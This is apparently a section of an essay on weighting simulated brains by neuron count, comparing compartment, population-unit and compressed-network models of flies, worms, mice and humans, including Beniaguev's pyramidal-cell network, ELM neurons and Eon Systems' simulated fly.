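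Even CT1 may be less divided than the imaging suggests. *Comparisons between the ON- and OFF-edge motion pathways in the Drosophila brain*, a study of the wiring, concluded that CT1 could inhibit its targets locally but did not rule out that it also inhibits them across the whole visual field. Such divisions also need not be permanent. In starburst amacrine cells, which help the retina detect motion, small groups of output sites act as separate units, but less so when researchers block inhibition. The number of functional compartments in these cells therefore depends partly on the signals they receive and, unlike the number of neurons, may change from one second to the next.

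### Imitating one cortical cell with a network

CT1 divides into parts visible under a microscope. In other cells, parts of the dendrites interact strongly and in complicated ways, so there may be no clean division. One way to measure how much such a cell computes is to find how large an artificial neural network must be to imitate it.

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) tested how large an artificial network had to be to reproduce the spiking of a detailed model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex. They fed the model random patterns of synaptic input, recorded its spikes, and trained networks to predict those spikes to the nearest millisecond. As a check, they first did the same with an integrate-and-fire neuron, for which a network with one hidden unit was enough. The pyramidal cell required seven layers of 128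 units each, or 896 units in total.

Most of the difference came from NMDA receptors, which let in current depending on the voltage around them, so a synapse with them responds more strongly when its neighbours are active. When the researchers removed the NMDA current from the model cell, a single layer of 128 units fit it about as well. They needed only four units to fit one branch of a different pyramidal cell, with nine synapses that had NMDA receptors.

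Some readers have used the result to convert biological neurons into artificial ones. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' institute in Jerusalem, reports that simulating a cortical neuron takes around 600 to 900 artificial "point neurons". *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons* (St Jules, 2021) puts the figure at about 1,000 and infers that ignoring it would probably lead us to underestimate the computing power of animal brains relative to artificial networks. On this reading, someone who weights by neuron count should perhaps count each pyramidal cell as 896 neurons.

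The fly's weight relative to a human's would depend heavily on the number 896. If each of the roughly 20 billion neurons in a human cortex counts as 896 units and every other neuron, including all of the fly's, counts as one, the human total rises from 86 billion to about 18 trillion. The fly's weight then falls from 1 in 614,000 to about 1 in 128 million. This is only an illustration, since cortical cells vary and nobody has shown that fly neurons are as simple as this assumes.

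Beniaguev and colleagues describe that number as an upper bound, because a much smaller network might exist that their training didn't find. They searched only two kinds of network, and *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that their results with four layers were already close to their best. The size also depends on what the network has to predict. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes work by Poirazi and Mel from 2003 in which two layers were enough to predict a pyramidal cell's output, but studies of that period tried to match the average firing rate rather than the time of each spike.

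In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) later fitted the same cell with a far more compact model. Beniaguev and colleagues' network has no memory, so at each step it must recompute the cell's state from a stretch of past input. The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron stores this state in a set of memory values, each of which decays at its own rate. At each step, a small network updates these values using the new input and their current levels, and the model computes the probability of a spike from the updated values.

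About 20 memory values were enough to reach the accuracy that Beniaguev and colleagues had called good. A variant was even smaller because it first added up the inputs that arrive close together on a dendrite, which suggests that much of what happens within a branch is close to simple addition.

| Model of the layer 5 cell | Adjustable parameters | What one might count |
|---|---|---|
| Network of Beniaguev and colleagues | about 10 million | 896 units |
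| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | — |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 1 neuron, or about 20 memory values |
| ELM neuron with branches | 8,000 | 1 neuron, or its memory values |

If we used 20 instead of 896 in the calculation above, the fly's weight would be about 1 in 3.3 million, 39 times as high. The two calculations differ only in the imitation; the fly, the human and the pyramidal cell are the same.

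The number of parameters is no more consistent than the number of units. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* describes a network of the same general kind as Beniaguev's, but with four layers of 40 units, far fewer than Beniaguev's 896. It has 31 million parameters, over three times as many as Beniaguev's, mainly because it divides time into steps of 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1. The parameter count thus depends on how finely the model divides time, just as the number of numerical compartments depends on how finely a model divides space.

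Both methods show that the pyramidal cell is more complex than a point neuron and combines its inputs in a highly nonlinear way. Spieler and colleagues also fitted ELM neurons to integrate-and-fire cells, and needed only a few memory values to do so. The two methods give different estimates of how much more complex the pyramidal cell is, and assigning a moral weight requires knowing the size of that difference.

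Learning gives another reason not to count the cell as 896 neurons. In a network of 896 real neurons, experience could change the connections between any of them. Beniaguev and colleagues propose that learning in a pyramidal cell can change only the connections in the first layer of the matching network, while the rest stay fixed because they describe how that type of cell works. On that view, most of the network's parameters are more like a description of the cell's physics than something the animal has learned.

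Calling each ELM neuron one neuron doesn't solve the problem either, because a designer can put as much inside it as they like. Spieler and colleagues gave a single ELM neuron 150 memory values and used it to decide whether a path connected two dots in an image of 128 by 128 pixels, fed in one pixel at a time. It was right 77% of the time, on a task where guessing is right half the time and a standard transformer failed to learn. This system would still count as only one neuron. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses networks of ELM neurons in which the experimenters can vary the number of neurons while holding the memory per neuron fixed, or the other way round. Changing only the memory per neuron would not affect a weight based on neuron count.

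These compact imitations may soon be used in simulated brains. *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry* (Davison and Appukuttan, 2022) discusses work by Oláh and colleagues that replaces detailed cells with trained networks to speed up large simulations. The units inside these networks don't correspond to pieces of dendrite, so counting them doesn't give the number of either kind of compartment. Only the number of cells represented stays the same after the replacement.

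### One worm in several versions

The worm *C. elegans* is a useful test because researchers have modelled its small nervous system at several levels of detail while keeping the wiring the same. Gleeson and colleagues (2018) built c302, a framework that can use one wiring diagram of 302 neurons to generate a network of integrate-and-fire cells, single-compartment cells with ion channels, or multicompartment cells.

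All of these represent 302 neurons, so counting represented neurons gives each the weight of one worm. The count of simulated units is the same for the first two but much higher for the third. The increase seems to come in the wrong place. Adding ion channels changes the cell's equations, so it can change how the cell responds to the same input. Dividing a cell into compartments might add very little if the voltage in a worm's short fibres is nearly uniform, or it might be essential if some of those fibres act separately.

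Because c302 holds the wiring constant, it can be used to find out which. A modeller could run the same stimulus through two versions that have identical channels but different compartments. If no neuron's effect on its targets changes, the compartments are only a numerical device. If some effects change, and the new behavior persists when the modeller divides the cells more finely, the compartments reflect something about the worm. The test requires realistic channels and synapses, and measurements of these are incomplete even for the worm.

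Zhao and colleagues published BAAIWorm, the partial worm mentioned earlier, in 2024. Its circuit has 136 neurons, each a multicompartment model with a realistic shape. The circuit moves a simulated body through a three-dimensional environment towards an attractive target, along a zigzag path like that of real worms. If each neuron had only ten compartments, counting compartments would give 1,360 units, four and a half times the number of neurons in a complete living worm.

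Detail can bring a simulated neuron closer to counting as a whole neuron, but it is much harder to see how it could make one count as more than that, except where the living cell is itself several units, as CT1 is. BAAIWorm probably deserves credit as a model for its detail, since it reproduces behavior that a cruder model might not, but even a perfect copy of its 136 worm neurons would still count as 136.

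### Nine million detailed cells

In 2025, researchers at the Allen Institute, Japan's University of Electro-Communications and several partners announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses across 86 regions, and it includes each neuron's branches and the currents across its membrane. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* describes another model with detailed neurons, which has 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses across eight regions of sensory cortex.

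By neuron count, the Fugaku model has about 105 millionths of a human's weight, the same as 64 flies or a twenty-fourth of a chicken. IBM's 2009 simulation, with 1.6 billion point neurons, has about 178 times that weight. This result is awkward for anyone who shares Markram's view of point neurons.

Counting the detail inside each neuron can reverse the order of the Fugaku and IBM models, depending on what is counted. If each cell in the Fugaku model had 100 compartments, the total would be 900 million, still only a little over half of IBM's. If each cell counted as 896 units, following Beniaguev and colleagues, the total would be about 8 billion, or five times IBM's. With 20 units per cell, following Spieler and colleagues, it would be 180 million, about a ninth of IBM's.

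Someone who thinks the mouse cortex should rank above IBM's model doesn't need any of these multipliers. They can count each of IBM's units as less than one neuron because it does too little of what a cat's neuron does, as the previous section considered for point neurons in general. No simulated cell can then count as more than one neuron, so a model can't get a higher neuron count than the animal it copies merely because the modeller had a faster computer.

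### Processes below the neuron

All of this assumes that what happens inside a neuron matters only through its effect on the rest of the brain. Brian Tomasik, whose essay on brain size appears on his website Reducing Suffering, has suggested that processes within neurons might have some ethical weight of their own. If so, an emulation that copies a brain only down to its neurons might deserve somewhat less weight than the original, even if it behaves identically, because it leaves those processes out.

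An argument that Tomasik attributes to Robert Wiblin gives some support to the view that detail inside a neuron adds to the count. A hypothetical "Mouse+" has the same brain as a mouse plus a lot of extra machinery, and can do everything the mouse can do and more. It seems plausible that the extra features should count for something. A living fly is arguably a "plus" version of its neuron-level emulation, because each of its cells also regulates its chemistry, moves molecules and switches genes on and off.

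But Wiblin's Mouse+ can do more than the mouse, whereas the living fly's extra machinery gives it no ability that the emulation lacks, if the emulation really does behave identically. Tomasik also describes consciousness as a concept with many components, such as learning, memory and self-modelling, that a brain can have to a greater or lesser degree. Someone who accepts this would ask which of those components the chemistry inside a cell adds to. The changes at synapses that store memories clearly add to memory, but the processes that merely keep the cell alive may not clearly add to any of them.

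The main reply to Tomasik is that a neuron's role in the brain's computation may be far simpler than its physics. For comparison, an engineer needs a complicated model with dozens of parameters to predict everything measurable about a transistor, but can treat each transistor as a switch when predicting what a digital chip will calculate. The switch model gets the transistor's response to heat wrong, but this doesn't matter for predicting the calculation. If neurons are similar, most of what goes on inside them implements a fairly simple operation, and an emulation that performs the operation some other way leaves out nothing important.

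This reply also casts doubt on the large networks from the previous experiments. Beniaguev and colleagues trained their network on random input, so it had to learn how the cell responds to patterns that might never occur in a living rat. ELSC's account calls the complexity they found "potential" and leaves the question of how much of it the brain uses to future work. A network that reproduced only what the cell does in the brain could be smaller than one that imitated everything the cell can do.

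Tomasik's essay makes a similar argument by comparing an algorithm running on a hearing aid with the same algorithm running on a supercomputer loaded with software it doesn't need. He argues that if we care about how many times the algorithm runs, the supercomputer gets less extra weight than its size suggests. He applies this to bees and humans, but it applies just as well to a neuron and a simpler device that does the neuron's job. Tomasik says he is undecided about weighting by brain size in general, and he thinks the question has no objectively right answer.

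The comparison with transistors has a weakness. Engineers design digital chips so that only a transistor's switching matters, but neurons evolved under no pressure to keep their physics separate from their function. In CT1, the thickness and length of the fibres, which a wiring diagram leaves out, keep 1,400 signals apart. Zanichelli and colleagues think that only experiments, combined with modelling, can settle which of these details an emulation needs.

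Such experiments could show that an emulation needs a process it currently omits, but not that the process should count as an additional unit. For example, adding neuropeptides to the point neuron that represents Usnea would probably improve the simulation of that cell without changing the number of neurons.

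## One unit for a whole group of cells

Dividing neurons into compartments gives a simulation more units than the animal has neurons, but population units give it fewer, because each represents the average activity of thousands or millions of cells. Modellers use them largely to save computation. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* cites a model of one human hemisphere, with millions of individually simulated neurons, that needs about 200 hours of processor-core time to produce 10 seconds of activity. Replacing the cells with averages makes it practical to run a model many times with different settings.

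### What the average keeps and discards

A population unit of this kind is also called a neural mass model. In the classic version, by Wilson and Cowan, one number E stands for the activity of a group of excitatory cells and another number I for a group of inhibitory cells. E follows an equation of this form, and I follows a similar one:

τ dE/dt = −E + F(aE − bI + P)

P is the outside input, a and b set how strongly the two groups affect E, and F is a curve that converts the total input into a level of activity. E moves towards that level at a speed set by τ. Wilson and Cowan chose the curve and the strengths to give sensible group behavior, rather than deriving them from a particular network of cells.

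Suppose a group of 1,000 cells fires 5,000 spikes per second in total. Every cell might fire 5 times per second, or 50 cells might fire 100 times per second while the rest are silent. E is the same in both cases, and it also doesn't record which pairs of cells tend to fire together.

Averaging a group of cells almost hides the activity of rare ones. The motor neuron MN9 lifts a fly's proboscis, but if a modeller averaged it with 999 neighbours, its firing would change the group's mean by only a thousandth of its own rate. Averages seem better suited to mammalian cortex, where many nearby cells respond alike. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* contrasts the fly with a common model of human cortex that sorts about 80,000 neurons into eight populations. The paper treats the fly's wiring as one large network without such groups.

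### A human brain with fewer units than a worm

*The Virtual Brain* (Sanz Leon, Knock and colleagues, 2013) describes a platform for simulating whole brains with population units. The user divides the brain into regions, puts a neural mass model in each one and connects these "nodes" according to a map of the brain's long-range fibres. The program can then turn the nodes' activity into signals that researchers compare with brain scans.

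The number of nodes varies widely. *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity* uses 68 regions for a human brain, and *Embedding Task-Based Neural Models into a Connectome-Based Model of the Cerebral Cortex* uses 998 nodes. *Selective Activation of Resting-State Networks following Focal Stimulation* covers each hemisphere's cortex with a mesh of 8,192 nodes. *Phase-dependent stimulation response is shaped by the brain's dynamic functional connectivity* uses only 29 areas for a macaque brain, citing limited computing power.

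| Brain | Nodes | Nodes relative to the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* |
|---|---|---|
| Macaque | 29 | 0.1 |
| Human, by region | 68 | 0.2 |
| Human, finer division | 998 | 3.3 |
| Human, cortical mesh | 16,384 | 54 |

If each node counts as one neuron, the 68-region human model gets less than a quarter of a worm's weight. Counting excitatory and inhibitory populations separately would double its count to 136, still less than half the worm's. The finest human model in the table gets about an eighth of a living fly's weight.

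Counting the neurons that the model represents gives a different answer. "Whole-brain" models of this kind usually cover only the cortex, which has roughly 20 billion neurons, so each of the 68 regions represents about 300 million, and the model would get 23% of a person's weight. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the term "whole brain" for models that incorporate at least 90% of the brain's neurons, but it's unclear whether a node incorporates the neurons it averages.

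Some models mix the two kinds of unit. *Multiscale co-simulation design pattern for neuroscience applications* describes a simulated mouse brain in which one small part of the hippocampus is modelled as individual neurons and the rest of the brain as neural masses. The modellers placed a virtual electrode in that part. Counting units would give it nearly all of the mouse's weight because the modellers wanted to record there.

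### Two equations for an infinite network

One might suspect that population units deserve little weight simply because they are crude. However, an average can sometimes reproduce a group's overall activity exactly. Montbrió, Pazó and Roxin (2015), in *Macroscopic description for networks of spiking neurons*, showed this for a network of simple spiking cells. The voltage of cell j follows:

dV_j/dt = V_j² + η_j + Js + I(t)

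The squared term makes the voltage shoot upwards once it is high enough. The cell then fires and its voltage resets to a very low value (in the derivation, the voltage peaks at plus infinity and resets to minus infinity). The constant input η_j differs between cells, while the outside signal I(t) is the same for all of them. The average activity that cells receive from the rest of the network is s, which is multiplied by a connection strength J.

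The derivation assumes that every cell connects to every other with the same strength, that spikes take effect instantly and that there are infinitely many cells. It also assumes that the constant inputs η_j follow a Lorentzian distribution (a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails) with centre η̄ and half-width Δ.

Montbrió and colleagues then propose that, among cells with the same η, the voltages also follow a Lorentzian curve. Its half-width is π times the firing rate of those cells and its centre is their mean voltage, so two numbers describe the whole distribution. There is still a pair of numbers for every value of η, but because the inputs are Lorentzian too, averaging over them leaves only one pair, the firing rate r and mean voltage v of the entire network:

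dr/dt = Δ/π + 2rv

dv/dt = v² + η̄ + Jr + I(t) − π²r²

The second equation looks like the equation for a single cell, except that the term −π²r² replaces the reset. When many cells fire, their voltages drop, which keeps the mean voltage from growing without limit.

To test the equations, the researchers simulated 10,000 spiking cells with η̄ = −5, J = 15 and Δ = 1. For these values the equations have two stable states, a quiet one and an active one with about 13 times the firing rate. The researchers started the network in the quiet state and temporarily gave all the cells extra current. The network jumped to the active state and stayed there after the current stopped. The two equations reproduced this, including the brief oscillations that occurred when many cells fired in step. Equations that have only a firing rate usually miss such oscillations. A follow-up, *Firing rate equations require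 a spike synchrony mechanism* (2017), argues that firing rate equations must represent synchrony to describe fast rhythms in inhibitory networks correctly.

"Exact" here means that the equations give the same r and v as the infinite network, not that they match a real brain, whose cells have limited connections and synapses that take time to act. A finite network also departs slightly from the equations, and when Montbrió and colleagues chose an input that made the activity chaotic, simulations that began close together soon diverged. Even for the infinite network, the claim that the voltages settle into a Lorentzian shape rests on theoretical arguments and simulations, since mathematicians had proved it only for a narrower class of systems. If every cell receives the same constant input, the voltages need not settle into that shape. Whether the inputs have a Lorentzian spread matters less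 in practice, because simulations with uniform or bell-curve spreads behaved very similarly.

The equations also don't specify which cells fire. To calculate when a particular cell fires, one would have to restore that cell's own equation and starting voltage.

### Counting a group of 1,000 cells

Suppose a modeller replaces 1,000 cells with one such unit. The simplest answer is to count it as one neuron, because it is one element with its own state and nothing inside it corresponds to a particular cell. Chalmers's replacement argument doesn't support a higher count. It requires each substitute to do what the original cell did, but after this replacement the rest of the brain can no longer receive different signals from different cells in the group.

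Ranking the 68-region human below a worm isn't obviously absurd. *Embedding Task-Based Neural Models* describes The Virtual Brain as mainly a simulator of resting-state activity, the activity of a brain with no particular task. A program that reproduces only this may well do less than a worm does. It is harder to accept that replacing the 68 regions with the 16,384-node mesh multiplies the weight by 241. Some of that increase might be deserved if the finer mesh produces new patterns of activity. But if neighbouring nodes all do the same thing, the extra nodes are like the extra compartments in a finely divided dendrite. Proix, Spiegler and Jirsa (2015), in *Large-scale brain dynamics*, noted that the structure of a connectome can change significantly with its resolution, and that researchers had not yet studied how this affects simulated activity.

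Counting the unit as 1,000 neurons removes the modeller's choice of mesh from the calculation. A brain may also rely more on the average activity of a group than on exact spikes, since cortical cells respond differently each time an animal meets the same stimulus. *Mechanistic bridges* examines a whole-brain model by Sacha and colleagues in which changes to receptors and cell properties shift the activity between patterns resembling wakefulness, anaesthesia and deep sleep. If being able to feel anything depends on which of these states a brain is in, the averages preserve a very important distinction.

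But the number 1,000 may appear nowhere in the program. Montbrió's two equations contain Δ, η̄ and J, but no number of cells. A modeller could document the unit as standing for a thousand neurons or a billion, and the program would do the same calculations. Counting represented neurons would give the billion-neuron version a million times as much weight because of a label. Taken literally, it could even give infinite weight, since the equations exactly match a network with infinitely many cells.

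Some population models do include the number of cells, because smaller groups fluctuate more. If each of 1,000 independent cells has a 1% chance of firing in a short interval, the share that fires typically varies by about 0.31 percentage points. For a million cells, it varies by about 0.01 percentage points. Going from a thousand cells to a million therefore makes the noise about 32 times smaller but multiplies the weight by 1,000. Whole-brain versions of these models often leave out such fluctuations.

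A third option is to count the quantities that vary independently. This would give Montbrió's unit a count of two, for its rate and its voltage. It fits Shriver's idea that neuron counts stand in for how much information a brain can process, and explains why CT1, the fly cell with about 1,400 separate contact areas, seemed to count for more than one. Tomasik similarly suggests in an essay on Reducing Suffering that two input neurons responding to the same stimulus may carry less information than two from different brain regions.

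This option is hard to apply to living cells, however. Suppose the activity of every pair in a group of 1,000 neurons has a correlation of 0.1. There are at least three reasonable ways to count:

- The group's average is as noisy as the average of about 10 independent cells.
- The participation ratio, a common measure of how many dimensions a set of signals occupies, gives about 91.
- No cell's activity follows exactly from the activity of the others, so a strict count gives 1,000.

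Using either of the smaller numbers could greatly reduce the weight of a real brain. If human neurons worked in groups of 100 that each counted as one, while fly neurons were all independent, the fly's weight relative to a human's would rise from 1 in 614,000 to 1 in 6,140. Tomasik thinks small brains have less redundancy and deserve more weight per neuron. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* gives some support for independence in the fly. It reports that small, independent sets of neurons best describe the fly brain's modelled activity, and that stimulating one set has little effect on cells outside it. But other analyses of the wiring have found short paths between almost any two neurons, and experiments on live flies are needed to show how far signals actually spread.

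Worst of all, the count could change from moment to moment. A person's neurons become much less independent during a seizure, but it would be strange to conclude that the person's welfare counts for less until the seizure ends. If intense pain also made large groups of cells fire together, the person's welfare would count for less when the pain was worst.

We can avoid this by counting the quantities that *could* vary independently given suitable input. A neuron that joins in a seizure can still respond separately at other times, so it keeps its place in the count. The same reasoning applied to point neurons that stay silent during one stimulus but respond to another. A population unit can't be counted as 1,000 neurons on these grounds, because no input can make it produce 1,000 separate responses. Montbrió's 10,000 spiking cells also add little to the count. They all receive the same outside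 signal and the same feedback, so no input can reach one without reaching the rest. On this view, a network with one unit for every neuron can still have a count close to two.

### Separate cells with shared parameters

A model can also simulate each cell separately while treating cells as a group in its settings. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a model of the cells that detect motion in the fly's right eye. It has 45,669 units and about 1.5 million connections. The cells are divided into 64 types and arranged in 721 columns, each covering one point in the visual field. Each unit has a voltage that drifts towards a resting level and changes with the signals from other cells, but the units don't spike.

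All cells of the same type share a resting voltage and a time constant, and all connections between the same two types share a strength per synapse. This leaves 734 free parameters: 65 resting voltages, 65 time constants and 604 synapse strengths. The model has 64 cell types, but one of them, CT1, has separate voltages and time constants in the two brain regions it covers. The researchers also gave CT1 one compartment per column in each region, or 1,442 units for a single cell. The total of 45,669 must include these compartments, since the other 63 types have at most 721 cells each, or 45,423 altogether. If CT1 is counted as one cell, the model represents about 44,228 neurons.

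| What one counts | Number | Share of a living fly's 140,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated units | 45,669 | 33% |
| Represented neurons | 44,228 | 32% |
| Free parameters | 734 | 0.5% |
| Cell types | 64 | 0.05% |

Lappalainen and colleagues fixed the wiring from connectome data and, without using recordings of neural activity, trained the free parameters to estimate motion in clips from an animated film. They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best at the task with the results of 26 earlier studies. The typical response across the versions correctly showed whether cells prefer light to brighten or dim for all 32 types whose preference was known. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect moving bright and dark edges. Some predictions were wrong, such as the response of Tm4 cells to a brief flash.

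A model with 734 parameters can still have 45,669 neurons, because cells that share parameters each have their own voltage. The parameters determine how a cell responds, and the voltage is its state at a given moment. Two T4 cells with identical parameters look at different parts of the scene, so one can respond to a moving edge while the other does nothing. Living cells of the same type also resemble each other, but researchers still count each one.

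Counting parameters would also give strange results for other models. Shiu and colleagues tuned only one parameter in their whole-brain model, the synapse strength, so its 127,400 cells would count as one. Minnick and colleagues reused the same constants in their model of the brain and nerve cord without retuning them, so its 172,433 units would count as zero.

Shared parameters make it easier for units to reach the same voltage. When the input is a uniform grey screen, all the cells of a type settle at the same voltage, apart from those near the edge of the simulated area. The 45,669 units then hold only about 65 different values. Their voltages diverge again when the input is a film, which is a good reason to count the values that could vary rather than those that differ at a given moment. Even so, the number that could vary independently may be below 45,669, because each frame supplies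 only 721 brightness values, one per column, and the recent history of those values determines every voltage in the model.

A modeller could go further and use one unit for each cell type, as Cowley's model of a courting male does in its 23-unit middle layer. Lappalainen and colleagues tested a milder form of merging, in which cell types shared parameters but each cell kept its own voltage. Treating the four subtypes of T4 as one type, and likewise for T5, did not make the predictions worse. Reducing all the types to three (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed) made the predictions about as poor as those of a model with random parameters. If the cells themselves were merged, a single unit for all 721 T4 cells of one subtype could signal that something was moving upwards but not where, and no choice of parameters could restore that information.

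## Smaller networks that reproduce a fly's behavior

Unlike a population model, a compressed model needn't start from the animal's cells. The modeller can train a small network to behave like the animal, regardless of how the network works internally. If a network with 2,000 units moves like a fly, someone who weights by neurons has to decide whether to give it the weight of 2,000 neurons or the weight of a fly.

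### Equivalent over what range, and at what level

Behavioral equivalence holds only over the range of inputs tested, so it is easy to achieve when that range is narrow. A single switch that extends a proboscis whenever sugar touches a sensor is equivalent to a fly if the only test is to offer sugar to hungry flies. Offering sugar to flies that have just eaten would expose the difference. Equivalence also depends on which outputs are compared, since two flies can follow the same flight path while beating their wings differently.

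Functional equivalence similarly depends on the level of detail. A model with 2,000 units, each holding one value, can't match 140,000 neurons cell for cell. But it might match the fly at a coarser level of description, such as one part storing the fly's heading and another updating it when the fly turns. A compressed model could therefore have all the organization that matters for welfare, if the individual neuron isn't the level that matters.

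### Networks that walk and fly

In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025) built a simulated fly body with 67 rigid parts and trained one network to make it walk and another to make it fly. During training, they rewarded each network for keeping the body on a path that a real fly had taken, and they also rewarded the walking network for copying the real fly's leg movements. According to Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, the walking network has four hidden layers of 512 units, or 2,048 in total, and the flight network has three layers of 256, or 768. These totals are 1.5% and 0.5% of the number of neurons in a fly's brain.

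The networks had learned more than a list of recorded movements, since they could also follow paths that the researchers had kept out of the training data. On 56 of these test flights, the simulated fly's position was typically within 0.25 mm of the real fly's, and its orientation within 5 degrees. On 3,200 test walks, the median error in orientation was 4 degrees, but the median error in position was 4 mm, slightly more than the length of the fly's body.

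Tomasik's essay on Reducing Suffering quotes counts of between 15 and 59 distinct behaviors for various insect species, but by that standard each of these networks has only about one. Neither network determines where the fly goes, because at every step it receives a command specifying how the body's position and orientation should change. The researchers folded the wings for walking and locked the legs for flight, so neither network can take off or land. They also trained a larger system that used vision to steer the flight network over bumpy ground or along a winding trench, but the program still assigned its height and speed.

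Both networks are also feedforward, so they have no memory and calculate each output from the current input alone. The walking network computes new values for all of its 2,048 units every 2 milliseconds and keeps none of the old ones. If a unit counts only when its state carries over from one moment to the next, the count for both networks is zero.

These networks may not stand in for any part of the brain. Vaxenburg and colleagues compare their role to that of the nerve cord, which turns commands from the brain into detailed movements. If the fly's neuron count covers only the brain, even a perfect substitute for the nerve cord would get no weight, however many units it had.

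NeuroMechFly, another simulated fly body, has controllers that respond to more of their surroundings. Vaxenburg and colleagues describe it as combining a hand-designed walking controller with a trained controller that uses sensory input to steer. In the 2024 version, a trained controller could guide the simulated fly over rough ground to the source of an odor, using vision to avoid an obstacle. This is closer to something a fly might do on its own, but it is still a single task.

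### Four neurons that store a heading

A far smaller network has a memory, which the walking and flight networks lack. A fly walking in the dark keeps track of which way it is facing. Its "compass" neurons form a ring in which each neuron responds most strongly to a different heading, and a bump of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. Theorists had generally assumed that only a large ring could do this smoothly, and that in a small one the bump would slide towards one of a few fixed headings whenever the fly stopped turning.

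Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, imaged the compass neurons of flies walking on a ball in darkness. They found no sign of favored headings, and the bump sometimes stayed in place for several seconds. They then showed mathematically that a ring of only four model neurons can store any heading. When the fly isn't turning, the input h_j to neuron j follows:

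τ dh_j/dt = −h_j + (1/N) Σ_k [J_I + J_E cos(θ_j − θ_k)] φ(h_k) + c

θ_j is the neuron's preferred heading, N is the number of neurons and c is a constant input. The function φ leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so only some of the neurons are active at once. J_I is negative and makes every neuron inhibit the others, while J_E makes neurons with similar preferences excite each other.

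Suppose the four neurons prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the first two are active. The difference d between their inputs shows where the heading lies between 0 and 90 degrees. If we subtract one neuron's equation from the other's, the inhibition and the constant input cancel, which leaves:

τ dd/dt = (J_E/4 − 1) d

If J_E is exactly 4, d never changes, so the network stores the heading indefinitely. If J_E is 1% too low, at 3.96, d falls to 37% of its starting value after 100τ, and the stored heading drifts towards 45 degrees. The same reasoning applies to each neighbouring pair, and the four pairs together cover the full circle. Noorman and colleagues note that three neurons would be enough in principle, with a different pattern of connections.

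Larger rings tolerate bigger errors in J_E, and their resistance to random noise rises in proportion to the number of neurons. The neurons in Shriver's chain of five only pass a signal along, whereas the extra neurons in a larger ring make the memory more reliable. It still seems odd to convert that reliability into moral weight. A fly whose compass had ten times as many neurons and drifted a tenth as much would navigate better, but there is no obvious reason why its pain would matter more.

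### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that follows taste cues to food, stops to groom itself when virtual dust builds up, and then eats. Andregg called it "a real uploaded animal" and said that nobody knows what it experiences, but that the company takes the possibility that it has experiences seriously. Two days later, Eon Systems explained in a technical account that trained and hand-designed parts produce much of the behavior, although the fly contains Shiu's point-neuron model of the whole brain and so seems to be the opposite of a compressed model.

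The program alternates between simulating the brain and the body. When the simulated fly touches sugar or collects dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. It then reads the activity of a few selected output neurons, converts it into simple commands such as "turn left" or "go faster", and simulates 15 milliseconds of body movement. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

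A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. Eon's simulated fly uses a handful of them. DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 controls forward speed, and a group linked to the antennae triggers grooming. The proboscis motor neuron MN9 triggers feeding. The team set by hand how strongly each one's activity affects the body. Andregg acknowledges that the team couldn't trace the real connections to the muscles, because nobody had scanned the body of the fly whose brain was used for the connectome.

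The brain model doesn't compute the leg movements either. They come from slightly modified NeuroMechFly controllers, which Eon Systems describes as trained to imitate a walking fly. The company compares its approach to predicting what a car will do from the positions of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine.

Vision contributes even less. The program runs Lappalainen's model of the fly's motion-detecting cells and feeds its output into the matching cells of the brain model. Eon Systems calls this activity somewhat "decorative" because it doesn't currently have much influence on what the fly does. In the brain model, neurons that detect an approaching object activate neurons involved in escape, but the team hadn't yet given the body an escape response.

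Outsiders also had few ways to check the connection between brain and body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, that connection was the new part of the project, and Eon hadn't released it when the article appeared.

### Which units deserve the credit

One way to judge how much a part contributes to a behavior is to consider whether the behavior would remain if something much simpler replaced that part. By this test, the controllers account for the fly's steps, because a joystick connected to them would also make it walk. The brain model contributes more to feeding, since the path from sugar to MN9 runs through its simulated cells. But the video gives little evidence even of that, because a program with a few rules, such as "groom when there is dust" and "turn towards sugar", might produce much the same scene. Shiu and colleagues' earlier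 tests of the brain model's predictions against live flies are better evidence.

The visual model gets almost no credit for any behavior, but adding one copy of it, with 45,669 units, to the 127,400 cells of the brain model raises the number of units by 36%. The cells it feeds into are already in the brain model, so this counts many neurons twice. Counting represented neurons avoids this, but it still gives full weight to cells whose activity hardly affects anything the fly does.

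Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected the 302-neuron connectome of the worm *C. elegans* to Vaxenburg's fly body to show how easily a trained controller can take over the job of producing behavior. Signals from 148 sensors in the body reached the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. A trained network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces for the fly's six legs. The researchers did not train the worm's network itself, and the combined model walked very much like a fly.

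Brunton and colleagues call this model scientifically meaningless. All of the learning took place in the network that drives the legs, and they argue that randomly connected units could have worked just as well as the worm's neurons. The hybrid walks like a fly and does nothing a worm does, but a count of represented neurons would give it the weight of one worm, and a count of fly neurons would give it zero.

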